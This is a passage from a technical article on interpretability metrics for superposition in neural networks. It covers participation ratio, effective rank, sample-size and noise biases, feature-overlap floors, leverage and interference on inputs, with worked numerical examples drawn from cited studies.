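| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| 50, and fifty eigenvalues of 1 | 51 | 14.1 | 3.9 |

All three columns are Hill numbers, as F is. Nunes, Alda and colleagues (2020), in *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity*, give their unit as "numbers equivalent", meaning the number of equal parts that would give the same value. With a parameter q, the family is

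D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q = 0 gives the rank, q = 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit as q approaches 1 gives the effective rank. A higher q gives less weight to small eigenvalues, so the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank for the same shares. A researcher who expects rare or weak features to matter has some reason to prefer the effective rank, since those features contribute little variance, but neither measure is the correct one.

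Papers also differ in the numbers they put into the formula. Roy and Vetterli define the effective rank using the singular values of a matrix, which for a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) applies it to the table of activations, whose singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots changes the spectrum 4, 2, 1, 1 to 2, 1.41, 1, 1 and raises the effective rank from 3.36 to 3.83. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if both used the same convention.

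### Distances between neighbours

Points around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 because they vary equally in both dimensions of the plane. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move within the shape that the data occupy. For the circle it is 1, because a point can move only along the curve.

Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, warns against treating effective dimensionality and intrinsic dimension as approximations of each other. A solid ball has an intrinsic dimension of 3, even when stretched into a long ellipsoid. The tutorial's entropy-based index is 3 for the ball but 2.5, 2 and 1.5 for three ellipsoids of different proportions. The ellipsoid with an index of 2 is not a flat disc, so an effective dimensionality of 2 does not mean that the data lie near a plane.

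Some estimators of intrinsic dimension use only the distances between nearby points. TwoNN, a popular one, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at that scale through a region of dimension D, the volume within a distance r grows as r^D, so the ratio r₁/r₂ falls below t with probability t^D. The median ratio is therefore 0.5 on a line, 0.71 on a plane and 0.93 in ten dimensions. The estimate is the D that best fits the observed ratios.

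Intrinsic dimension is related to the active-feature count. Suppose the three colours in the plane appear one at a time with varying strengths. The activations then lie on three rays from the origin. Their intrinsic dimension is 1, while their PR is 2 if the colours are equally common. If two colours appear at a time, the intrinsic dimension is 2. More generally, inputs that share the same k active features lie on a flat piece of dimension k if the strengths vary independently and k is no larger than d. We could therefore, in principle, estimate k from the distances between nearby activations.

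There would rarely be enough data. There are about 1.05 billion ways to choose 4 active features out of 400, so an input's nearest neighbours would almost always have a different set of active features, and their distances would reflect how the combinations are arranged. Noise is also an obstacle because at very short distances it can vary in every dimension even when the signal does not.

### The ceiling at d

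The covariance matrix of a d-dimensional layer has d eigenvalues, however many features the layer represents. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank cannot exceed the rank, which cannot exceed d. The same upper bound applies to the participation ratio.

The layer with 400 features in 100 dimensions reaches this ceiling exactly. Each feature is active independently with probability p and has strength 1, so its variance is p(1 − p). The covariance matrix of the activations is

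C = p(1 − p)WWᵀ = p(1 − p)(m/d)I,

where the last step uses the even spread of the directions. All 100 eigenvalues are 0.0396 when an average of 4 features are active and 0.36 when an average of 40 are. They are equal to one another in both cases, so both the participation ratio and the effective rank are 100 at k = 4 and at k = 40.

Both measures would also be 100 for a layer with 100 features at right angles and no superposition, or for one with 4,000 evenly spread features. The total variance rises about ninefold between the sparse and the dense setting, but neither measure depends on overall scale. Total variance is not a good substitute, since doubling the strength of every feature quadruples it without making the layer more crowded.

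Covariance alone cannot show that a layer is in superposition, whatever formula is applied to the eigenvalues. For any covariance matrix, one can construct a layer with at most d features that has the same matrix, by placing one feature along each eigenvector and letting the features' strengths vary independently, with the eigenvalues as variances. Evidence of superposition has to come from something else, such as the sparsity that SAEs rely on.

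### When dimensionality does carry information

Trained layers are often far below the ceiling, and one reason is that features occur together. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the effect of correlation with four variables in a ring, where neighbours have correlation ρ and opposite variables have correlation ρ². The rank stays at 4 for any ρ below 1, but the effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9.

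Suppose the 400 features form 40 groups of ten, and all the features in a group switch on together. The activations are then sums of at most 40 group vectors, so PR cannot exceed 40. If each group is active 1% of the time, the average k is still 4, but about a third of inputs have ten or more active features, compared with fewer than 1% when the features are independent. The low PR here reflects co-occurrence, which makes crowded inputs more common.

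Dimensionality can also be low for reasons unrelated to crowding. If 100 features are at right angles, and ten have a variance of 10 while the other ninety have a variance of 1, PR is 190²/1,090 ≈ 33, even though there are still 100 features and none of them overlap.

A low effective dimensionality also doesn't show that a layer has room to spare. The 2025 paper on attention outputs treats them as low-rank, with activations concentrated in a subspace of the available dimensions. If 400 features all lie within 40 of a layer's 100 dimensions, the feature load m/d is four, which understates the crowding because there are ten features for each dimension they use.

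Dimensionality is most useful when a researcher expects a small number of underlying variables and the layer has ample capacity to represent them. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained deep linear networks to predict where an action leads. The environment was a row of S states, and an action moved the position by up to A steps. The input coding did not make neighbouring states similar. With short moves, the last hidden layer had a high participation ratio and no clear order. With long moves, its activations collapsed onto a low-dimensional arrangement that followed the order of the states. The value of A needed for this collapse grew in proportion to S. For a simplified environment in which the states form a ring, Ratzon and Barak derive a formula for the participation ratio of the best linear predictor. With 100 states, the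 formula gives about 32 when A is 1 and about 4 when A is 10.

*Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) estimates how many variables two views of the same data share. It trains encoders on the two views and applies the participation ratio to the covariance between their outputs. The method explicitly requires encoders with many more output dimensions than the resulting estimate. If the estimate is close to the number of output dimensions, that number may be limiting it.

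A low PR can also reveal a failed training run. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight language models the size of GPT-2 small that differed only in random initialisation and training data order. Five converged to a similar quality and three were clearly worse. The good models' PR averaged 98 to 107 out of 768 dimensions over the first five layers, while the bad models' averaged 30 to 46. Two of the bad models had fallen to 2.2 and 1.1 in a single layer.

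Oskin measured interpretability by testing how well a unit's weights identify the eight tokens that drive it most strongly. The three bad models scored 41 to 49%, higher than the five good ones at 34 to 38%. Oskin attributes this to collapsed representations having less variety left to predict. Comparisons of explanations across models should therefore also report model quality, since a layer may be easy to explain because it represents very little.

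### Why small samples give low values

Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low when the sample is small. The reason is easiest to see in another form of the definition. For activations with zero mean, PR is

(average squared length of h)² / (average of (h·h′)²),

where h and h′ are the activations on two independently drawn inputs. If the activations vary in many directions, two random inputs tend to be nearly at right angles, so the denominator is small and PR is large.

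With P inputs, the usual calculation averages over all P² pairs, including each input paired with itself. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, far larger than a typical inner product between different inputs. For the layer with 400 features in the sparse setting, the average of (h·h′)² is about 0.157 for two different inputs and 19.7 for an input paired with itself. With 100 inputs, one pair in a hundred is a self-pair, and the overall average becomes

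0.99 × 0.157 + 0.01 × 19.7 ≈ 0.35.

In the sparse setting, the estimate of PR drops to about 45, although the true value is 100. In the dense setting, 100 inputs give about 49. The sparse estimate is lower because the lengths of the activation vectors vary more.

Unequal sample sizes cause a larger distortion. Dense inputs are rare, so a researcher might have 10,000 sparse inputs but only 100 dense ones. The estimates would be about 99 for the sparse inputs and 49 for the dense ones, so dimensionality would seem to halve as load rises even though it has not changed.

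Neuroscientists have a further problem, because they record only some of the neurons in a brain region. For P inputs, Q recorded neurons and a true participation ratio γ, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/PR_estimated ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

The estimate holds when γ, P and Q are all large and the overall size of responses is similar across inputs and across neurons. With γ = 50, P = 200 and Q = 100, the estimate is about 29. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, which leaves only the error from the limited number of inputs.

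The correction leaves out the self-pairs. Subtracting the mean complicates this, because the mean is itself an average over the inputs, and the full formula contains products involving up to four of them. Chun and colleagues average each product only over combinations in which all the inputs differ, and do the same for neurons. To compute these averages efficiently, they sum over all combinations and subtract the terms with repeats. The averages give unbiased estimates of the numerator and the denominator. Their ratio is still slightly biased, though the bias was visible in the tests only for very small samples.

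The first test used synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50 and added noise. Chun and colleagues first varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 neurons, then varied the number of neurons while keeping 200 inputs. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges, while the usual one depended heavily on the sample size.

They then used four sets of brain recordings made while animals or people viewed natural images: one from mouse visual cortex, two from different macaque visual areas, and one from human brain scans. The true dimensionality of these data is unknown, so they tested whether each estimate stayed the same when computed from fewer images or neurons. The corrected estimate changed least in all four. Stability alone does not show that an estimate is right, but together with the synthetic result it is good evidence for the correction.

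For the language model, they used Meta's Llama 3 and recorded its activation at the last token of each sentence, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Each layer has 4,096 dimensions. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the usual estimate cannot exceed 47 in any layer, because 48 points with their mean subtracted span at most 47 dimensions. The usual estimate was much too low but still followed the broad rise and fall of dimensionality across the layers. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. Correcting for neurons alone made no noticeable difference, as expected when none are missing.

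The correction assumes that inputs are drawn independently, which is roughly true when only one token is taken from each sentence. Many studies instead pool all the tokens of a text. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and often many active features, so their activations may be unusually similar. Removing self-pairs doesn't remove that similarity. With pooled tokens, it would be safer to exclude all pairs from the same passage.

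Chun and colleagues also built a local version that estimates intrinsic dimension using only points within a chosen radius of each input. On noisy synthetic data from a curved surface, it approached the true value as the radius shrank, whereas TwoNN gave a value far too high. It also gave a much lower value than TwoNN on recordings from macaque visual cortex. This estimate combined the correction for small samples with a noise-removal method that needs two recordings of each response.

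### Noise that raises the estimate

Noise tends to bias the participation ratio upwards. Oskin's values come from a table with one row for each candidate token, which holds the average activation when that token appears at a fixed position in different contexts. Because each average covers a limited number of contexts, it contains some error. If the error has the same variance in every direction, it adds the same amount to each eigenvalue:

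C_measured ≈ C_true + (σ²/n)I,

where σ² is the variance of a token's activation across contexts and n is the number of contexts.

A small addition of this kind can double PR. If a layer has 100 dimensions, ten with a variance of 1 and the rest with none, its PR is 10. Adding 0.05 to every eigenvalue raises PR to 15²/11.25 = 20. The error also varies between models, and Oskin found that σ² differed by a factor of 700 across the eight. Better models tend to have a larger σ², because their representation of a token changes more with its context, so this bias could have exaggerated their advantage in dimensionality.

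Oskin also describes a bias in the opposite direction. The eigenvalues of a finite sample are more spread out than the true ones, which makes variance look more concentrated and lowers PR. The self-pairs in Chun and colleagues' calculation have the same effect.

To remove the biases, Oskin divides the contexts into two halves and computes a table from each. He subtracts the means, multiplies each entry of a token's row in one table by each entry of its row in the other, and averages the products over tokens. This gives a cross-covariance matrix, which he makes symmetric before taking its participation ratio. The true part of a token's average is the same in both tables, so it remains in the products. Because the errors are independent between the halves, their products average to zero and the added ridge disappears in expectation.

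The corrected participation ratio differed from the original by less than one for every model. The gap between the good and the bad models was more than 50, so averaging error cannot explain it. Oskin writes that this procedure removes both biases, but his explanation covers only the upward one. Both tables contain the same finite set of tokens, so splitting the contexts does not correct the bias from using a limited number of tokens. Chun and colleagues' method for noisy recordings addresses both biases by multiplying values from two separate trials and leaving out repeated inputs.

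### One token can dominate the spectrum

In many language models, a few entries of an activation vector are vastly larger than the rest. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier findings that these massive activations typically number fewer than ten. They behave like constants, in that replacing them with their average over many inputs has almost no effect, but setting them to zero badly damages the model.

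*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows how massive activations, which occur mainly on the first token of a text, affect the eigenvalue spectrum. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. If the mean is not subtracted, the largest eigenvalue is at least M/(M + R) of the sum of all eigenvalues. The paper uses this to bound an entropy of the spectrum, but the result also limits the participation ratio, which cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue's share.

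Suppose the first token has a vector of length 100, and 1,000 other tokens have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 100 dimensions. M is 10,000 and R is 1,000, so the largest share is at least 0.91 and PR is at most 1.21. Without the first token, PR would be close to 100 after correcting for sample size. Subtracting the overall mean barely helps, because one token in a thousand hardly shifts the mean.

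The effect is large in real models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with up to about 8 billion parameters and found that entropy fell in the same layers where the first token's vector suddenly grew. When they removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B, its vector stayed no more than about twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Leaving out the first token, or subtracting a separate mean at each position, should remove most of this effect from a dimensionality measurement.

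The choice of tokens probably also explains an apparent contradiction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Llama 3's activations are most compressed in the middle layers, while Chun and colleagues found that dimensionality rises towards the middle layers and then falls. Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence, so the first token's massive activations never entered their covariance matrix.

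## How much feature directions overlap

Dimensionality measures combine all the features into one covariance matrix, so they cannot show which features overlap. Researchers need the feature directions to see this. They can take these from the weights in a toy model, and usually estimate them from an SAE's decoder in a trained network.

### The matrix of inner products

As before, the columns of W are the feature directions, each of length 1. The product WᵀW is an m × m table with the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. For the three colours in the plane it is:

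| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Green | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Each row shows how a reading along one feature's own direction responds to every feature at full strength.

Coherence is the largest absolute value off the diagonal, so it describes the pair that overlaps most. Mean squared overlap is the average of the squares of all m(m − 1) off-diagonal entries, and its square root gives a typical overlap. For the colours, coherence is 0.5 and mean squared overlap is 0.25. In larger codes, coherence can be high even when mean squared overlap is low. If two of 400 features had the same direction, coherence would be 1, but that pair would add only about 0.00001 to the mean squared overlap.

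Neither number shows whether an overlap is positive or negative. The sign matters because a ReLU removes negative false readings, as in the colour example, but leaves positive ones. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to learn negative overlaps where possible for this reason.

### The dimensionality of a single feature

A per-feature measure shows how the overlap is distributed. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

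Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator is the squared length of the direction, which is near 1 for a fully represented feature and 0 for one the network ignores. The denominator counts how many features share the direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each colour has D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3.

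Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 features and 30 dimensions and varied the sparsity to see how many dimensions each feature would get after training. Over a wide range of sparsity, the network arranged its features in antipodal pairs, and the average stayed close to 1/2 a dimension per feature. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, each corresponding to a shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. When seven features formed a pentagon with an antipodal pair at right angles to it, five had a dimensionality of 2/5 and two had 1/2, a difference that the average of 3/7 does not show. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this tidy geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

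In this example the dimensionalities add up to 5 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions the seven features occupy. Elhage and colleagues noticed that dimensionalities generally add up to the number of dimensions when features are "packed efficiently", though they did not define that phrase precisely.

### The floor on mean squared overlap

When m exceeds d, the mean squared overlap between directions is always above zero, and its smallest possible value depends only on m and d. The derivation takes four steps.

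1. The sum of the squares of all entries in WᵀW equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, as it does for any symmetric matrix.
2. WᵀW has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, because the directions lie in d dimensions. They add up to m, the sum of the diagonal entries.
3. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total add up to least when the numbers are equal. Each eigenvalue is then m/d, and the sum of squares is d × (m/d)² = m²/d.
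4. The diagonal accounts for m of this sum. The off-diagonal entries must contribute at least m²/d − m = m(m − d)/d, and there are m(m − 1) of them.

Dividing gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The floor on the mean squared overlap is 1/4 for the colours, and they reach it. For 400 features in 100 dimensions, the floor is 300/39,900 ≈ 0.0075, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.087. The layer in the running example reaches this floor because it is a tight frame, a code whose eigenvalues are equal. The derivation doesn't use the active-feature count k, so the mean squared overlap is 0.0075 whether an average input has 4 active features or 40.

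Coherence can't be smaller than the typical overlap, so it is at least 0.087 here. It equals that minimum only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, as the colours do. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* notes that such equal-angle arrangements are possible only when m is at most d(d + 1)/2, and that even then they don't exist for every m and d.

The third step also relates mean squared overlap to the participation ratio (PR) of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The squared eigenvalues add up to m²/PR, so for unit directions the mean squared overlap is (m/PR − 1)/(m − 1). With 400 directions spread evenly through only 40 of the 100 dimensions, PR is 40 and mean squared overlap is 9/399 ≈ 0.023, three times the floor. Because m and PR determine mean squared overlap, it adds no information to them. Like any single average, it can hide differences between features that the individual entries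 and rows of WᵀW show.

### Reaching the floor without learning anything

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) argue in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that a code near the floor is not necessarily well designed. One of their examples is an extreme case, built from several copies of the same set of perpendicular directions. With four copies of 100 directions, each feature overlaps completely with three others and not at all with the remaining 396, so the mean squared overlap is 3/399 ≈ 0.0075, exactly the floor. But four features share each direction, and no reader of any kind can tell which of the four is active. The 400-feature example therefore needs the further assumption that its overlap is spread thinly over many pairs.

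Their main argument concerns random codes and uses a quantity called leverage. The leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ.

A feature's leverage measures its share of the space. It lies between 0 and 1, and if the feature directions span the space, the leverages of all the features add up to d, the number of dimensions. A feature with a dimension to itself has a leverage of 1. If four features share one direction and no other feature overlaps with it, each has a leverage of 1/4.

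Leverage determines how well a linear readout can separate a feature from the rest. Suppose we choose a readout vector b that responds to feature i with exactly 1, so that b·wᵢ = 1, and we want its squared responses to all the other features to add up to as little as possible. The total over all features, including i, is bᵀWWᵀb. Minimising this under the constraint gives b = (WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ/hᵢ and a total of 1/hᵢ. Feature i contributes 1, so the smallest possible sum of squared overlaps with the others is

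1/hᵢ − 1.

Borobia and colleagues claim no originality for this formula, which they trace to a 1969 signal-processing method. They use it to define a ratio: the mean squared overlap under the best readouts, divided by the floor. In terms of leverage, it is

R = (Σ 1/hᵢ − m) / (m²/d − m).

Since the leverages add up to d, the sum of 1/hᵢ is smallest when every leverage equals d/m. R is then 1, and any unevenness raises it. The amount by which R exceeds 1 is exactly a weighted measure of how far the leverages are from d/m, with the most weight on features whose leverage is small.

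For example, a code can arrange four features in two dimensions as two antipodal pairs at right angles. Each feature then has a leverage of 1/2, and R = (8 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 1. If instead one feature has a dimension to itself and the other three share the second dimension, the leverages are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and R = (10 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 1.5.

Random directions give no feature a systematic advantage, so their leverages are nearly equal and R is close to 1. Borobia and colleagues generated seven random codes with the same numbers of features and dimensions as published dictionaries, and all seven had R between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Chance variation is larger in smaller codes, and R was 1.0049 for 400 random directions in 200 dimensions. It should be about the same for 400 directions in 100 dimensions, because R exceeds 1 by roughly 2/m for m random unit vectors.

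Leverage also helps resolve the question that Elhage and colleagues left open. Dimensionality describes a feature read along its own direction, whereas leverage describes it under the best readout. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that Dᵢ never exceeds hᵢ, so the dimensionalities add up to at most d. They add up to exactly d only when every feature is best read along its own direction, and whenever that holds they do reach d, which gives "packed efficiently" a precise meaning.

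The random baseline depends on the readout. With plain inner products, random unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/d on average. For 400 features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.010, a third above the floor. A random code reaches the floor only with the best readouts.

| 400 features in 100 dimensions | Mean squared overlap, own directions | Mean squared overlap, best readouts | Coherence |
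|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, overlap shared among many pairs | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | at least 0.087 |
| Four copies of 100 perpendicular directions | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 1 |
| Random directions | 0.0100 | 0.0076 | about 0.43 |
| Evenly spread within 40 of the dimensions | 0.023 | 0.023 | at least 0.15 |

### Released dictionaries compared with random codes

Borobia and colleagues computed R for 40 published matrices with between 576 and 4,096 dimensions and feature loads from 4.5 to 85.3. The calculation needs only the matrix of directions, with no model and no text. The paper describes the collection in two ways. Its introduction calls all 40 sparse autoencoders, while its abstract counts 24 SAE decoders and 16 MLP down-projections, which are matrices whose columns are the directions that individual neurons write. The abstract is probably right, since the account of the experiment also includes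 the down-projections of a model called LFM2.5-350M. (An earlier version of the paper has the title *Linear-Readout Floors and Threshold Recovery for Computation in Superposition*. It misstated the best readout, among other errors that the current version corrects.)

All 40 matrices had a higher ratio than a random code of the same size, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. Judged by this measure alone, random directions would score better than every published dictionary, although they represent nothing. An SAE whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions would also score very well.

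At the highest ratio, the mean squared overlap is only 20% above the floor, so a typical overlap is about 10% larger than it has to be. But a small average excess can come from a few features that are very hard to read. Suppose that four of the 400 features in the running example had a leverage of 1/80 and the other 396 shared the rest equally. R would be 1.24. For each of the four, the squared overlaps of even the best readout would add up to 79, compared with about 3 for each of the others. A list of the lowest leverages is therefore more useful than R to anyone studying a mechanism that depends on one particular feature.

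The ratio depended much more on the layer than on the size of the dictionary. In the model Qwen3-8B, the dictionary for layer 17 had the highest ratio of all, 1.2018, and the one for the last layer had 1.0178. The pattern across layers differed between models. For one layer of Pythia-160M, dictionaries with feature loads of 5.3, 42.7 and 85.3 had ratios of 1.0674, 1.0749 and 1.0734, even though the standard deviation of the leverages rose from 28% to 47% of their mean. The ratio hardly changed because it depends mostly on the features with the lowest leverage, and the extra spread was apparently among those with higher leverage.

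Training an SAE might produce uneven leverage regardless of the activations. To test this, Borobia and colleagues compared two sets of SAEs that the research group EleutherAI had trained with the same recipe and data, one for the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one for an untrained copy with random weights. The ratios for ten layers of the untrained copy were between 1.0038 and 1.0065. In the trained model, the ratio was higher in all ten layers, with a minimum of 1.0105.

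This is good evidence that most of the excess in SmolLM2 comes from what the model learned. The SAEs on the random copy still have slightly higher ratios than purely random directions, so fitting an SAE seems to add a little unevenness. The lowest ratio in the collection, 1.0055, is within the range for the random copy, so we can't attribute an excess that small to learning without a similar control for the model it came from. Borobia and colleagues know of no other such pair of SAE sets, so the result comes from one small model.

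They did not test which learned structure makes leverage uneven. Correlation between features is one plausible cause. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that occur together lay side by side when there was no room to keep them at right angles. Each feature in such a group would have less leverage than an isolated one. If correlation is the cause, a higher ratio would reflect the structure of the data and need not be a fault in the dictionary.

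Leverage depends on the lengths of the directions, so Borobia and colleagues scale every direction to length 1. Otherwise, shrinking a few columns of a random code would change its ratio by more than any dictionary's excess. Latents that are never active can also affect the result, because each has a direction that takes up leverage even though it plays no part in the SAE's output. This problem is likely to be worst in the widest dictionaries. Removing these latents requires running the SAE on text, which the study deliberately avoided.

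### Overlap in language models of different widths

Unlike the directions in an SAE dictionary, which have to be estimated, a large set of directions in a language model can be read directly from its weights. The model's last matrix, the language-model head, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of that row with the final activation is the token's score as the next token. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses tokens as stand-ins for features, which it calls a naive mapping, and measures the overlap between all pairs of rows after scaling each to length 1. The study covers four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion), and the four sizes of GPT-2.

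Mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. Doubling the width halves the mean squared overlap and makes a typical overlap about 30% smaller. In the paper's toy networks under strong superposition, the loss came from these squared overlaps and also fell roughly as 1/d when feature frequencies were fairly even. In the language models, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d to the power −0.91, which is close to 1/d.

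Random directions would produce the same overlap trend. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the lowest possible mean squared overlap is 0.00098 and the average for random directions is 0.00100. Both shrink as 1/d when the vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the trend does not show that training arranges tokens better than chance. It is evidence against wider models packing their tokens into the same small number of dimensions, because overlap would then stop falling. In the toy networks, the variation in squared overlap revealed more structure than the mean. Squared overlaps varied less from pair to pair among strongly represented features than among random directions, so the angles between those features were closer to equal than chance would make them.

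The rows of the language-model head are also a special kind of direction because the model uses them to read the final activation. Their inner products compare one token's readout with another's, but don't directly measure how much one token's readout responds to what the model writes for a different token.

### Directions that overlap but read cleanly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this distinction precise. They give every feature two vectors: a representation vector, along which the network writes it, and a probe vector, along which a reader recovers it. In the terms used here, these are the feature's direction wᵢ and its readout vector bᵢ. If the active features have strengths xⱼ, the reading of feature i is

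bᵢ·h = xᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ xⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ), summed over j ≠ i.

For an accurate reading, bᵢ·wᵢ must be close to 1 and bᵢ·wⱼ must be small for every j ≠ i. These requirements are the same whatever the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ, because the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ does not appear in the expression above.

Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not at right angles. Each feature's readout is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both can be read perfectly. For example, if the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (1/2, √3/2), the directions are 60 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.5. The readouts are then (1, −1/√3) for cat and (0, 2/√3) for happy. Suppose a text has a cat strength of 1 and a happy strength of 0.6.

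| | True strength | Reading along its own direction | Reading with its own readout vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Happy | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Two features in two dimensions are not in superposition. Each has a leverage of 1, so a perfect readout exists, but its dimensionality is only 0.8 because that measure assumes the feature is read along its own direction.

Garg and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen on a large scale under superposition. They start with nearly perpendicular directions c₁, …, cₘ and add a multiple of one shared vector to all of them. The readouts are the same cᵢ plus a multiple of a different shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first. We can adapt this to the running example by giving the layer two extra dimensions, one for each shared vector. If each shared part has length 3, any two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9,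 and so do any two readouts. A feature's direction and its own readout have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Yet each bᵢ·wⱼ is exactly cᵢ·cⱼ, as in the original layer. A researcher who computed only the overlaps between directions would get a mean squared value of about 0.81, more than 100 times the floor, even though the features can be read out just as well as before.

Reading overlapping directions accurately requires longer vectors. If all directions and readouts have length 1 and the reading errors are close to zero, each readout must nearly coincide with its direction, and different directions must be nearly perpendicular. But a longer readout amplifies any noise in the activation. In the example with cat and happy, the readouts have length 1.15, so they pick up 15% more noise than a unit vector would. If the directions were only 10 degrees apart, the length would be 5.8.

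Separate readouts do not remove the minimum overlap either. If the readouts are the columns of B, the matrix BᵀW, which contains every bᵢ·wⱼ, still has rank at most d. Borobia and colleagues show that its mean squared off-diagonal entry is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)) whenever each readout responds to its own feature with 1. Garg and colleagues' argument therefore does not change the minimum. It applies to how researchers measure a particular code, because WᵀW can greatly overstate the overlap that affects the code's readings.

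### Which matrix to measure, and against what

For a proposed mechanism, the relevant matrix is BᵀW, where B contains the readouts the network itself uses. In the invented example about closing quotations, a later component reads the feature "inside a quotation", and that component's input weights give the readout vector. The inner products of this vector with the directions of all the other features form the relevant row of the matrix. The mean square of the row measures the typical overlap, and its largest entries identify the features most likely to disturb the reading.

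SAEs also provide readouts. Garg and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoder and decoder usually have different weights for the same latent, which has caused some confusion about which is the feature's true direction. In their framework, the decoder gives the direction and the encoder gives a readout. But this readout shows how the SAE separates features, and a component of the network may read the same feature along a different vector. A probe trained by a researcher has the same limitation.

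Each row needs to be divided by its diagonal entry bᵢ·wᵢ before entries are compared, because otherwise shrinking the readouts makes the overlap look smaller. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with three directions arranged like the colours. Multiplying the readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduces the largest off-diagonal entry to 1/20, apparently far below the minimum of 1/2. But the diagonal entries shrink by the same factors, so after the division the largest off-diagonal entry is 1/2 again.

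The resulting mean squared overlap, divided by the floor, is the product of two ratios. The first, R, depends only on the directions and assumes the best readouts. The second compares the actual readouts with the best ones, so it measures how much of the overlap different readouts could avoid. Reporting the ratios separately lets a researcher tell whether a high value comes from crowded directions or poor readouts.

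R should be compared with a random control that has the same m and d, directions scaled to the same length, and readouts chosen by the same rule. Suppose a trained layer with 400 features in 100 dimensions has a mean squared overlap of 0.0085 when each feature is read along its own direction. That is 15% below the 0.0100 for random directions read the same way. But it is 12% above the 0.0076 for random directions under their best readouts, so a control with mismatched readouts would make the layer seem worse than chance. If the directions come from an SAE, latents that are never active should be left out first, and the more informative control is a second SAE trained with the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of the model.

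## Interference on actual inputs

Overlap is a fixed property of a code, so it can't show which inputs are hard to read. An overlap between two features causes an error only when one of them is active and something reads the other. For an activation with strengths x₁, …, xₘ, scale the readout vector bᵢ so that bᵢ·wᵢ = 1. The interference on feature i is then

eᵢ = Σ xⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ), summed over j ≠ i,

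and the reading is xᵢ + eᵢ. Absent features drop out of the sum. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that the contributions can reinforce or cancel one another, and that a single active feature is enough to give an absent one a nonzero reading.

### How the error grows with k

Suppose the active features are unrelated and each has strength 1. Squaring the sum gives one squared overlap for each active feature, plus products of different overlaps. If positive and negative overlaps are equally common, these products average to about zero. The variance of eᵢ is therefore about k times the mean squared overlap, and the typical error, its square root, grows as √k. If strengths vary, the variance is also multiplied by the mean squared strength.

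The layer with 400 features in 100 dimensions has a mean squared overlap of 0.0075, the lowest possible for its size. The table compares the layer's sparse and dense settings, using a simple reader that marks a feature as present when the feature's reading exceeds 0.5.

| | k = 4 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature load (m/d) | 4 | 4 |
| Effective number of features (F) | 400 | 400 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 100 |
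| Mean squared overlap | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Typical interference | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| False detections per input | about 1 | about 65 |
| Missed features per input | almost none | about 7 |

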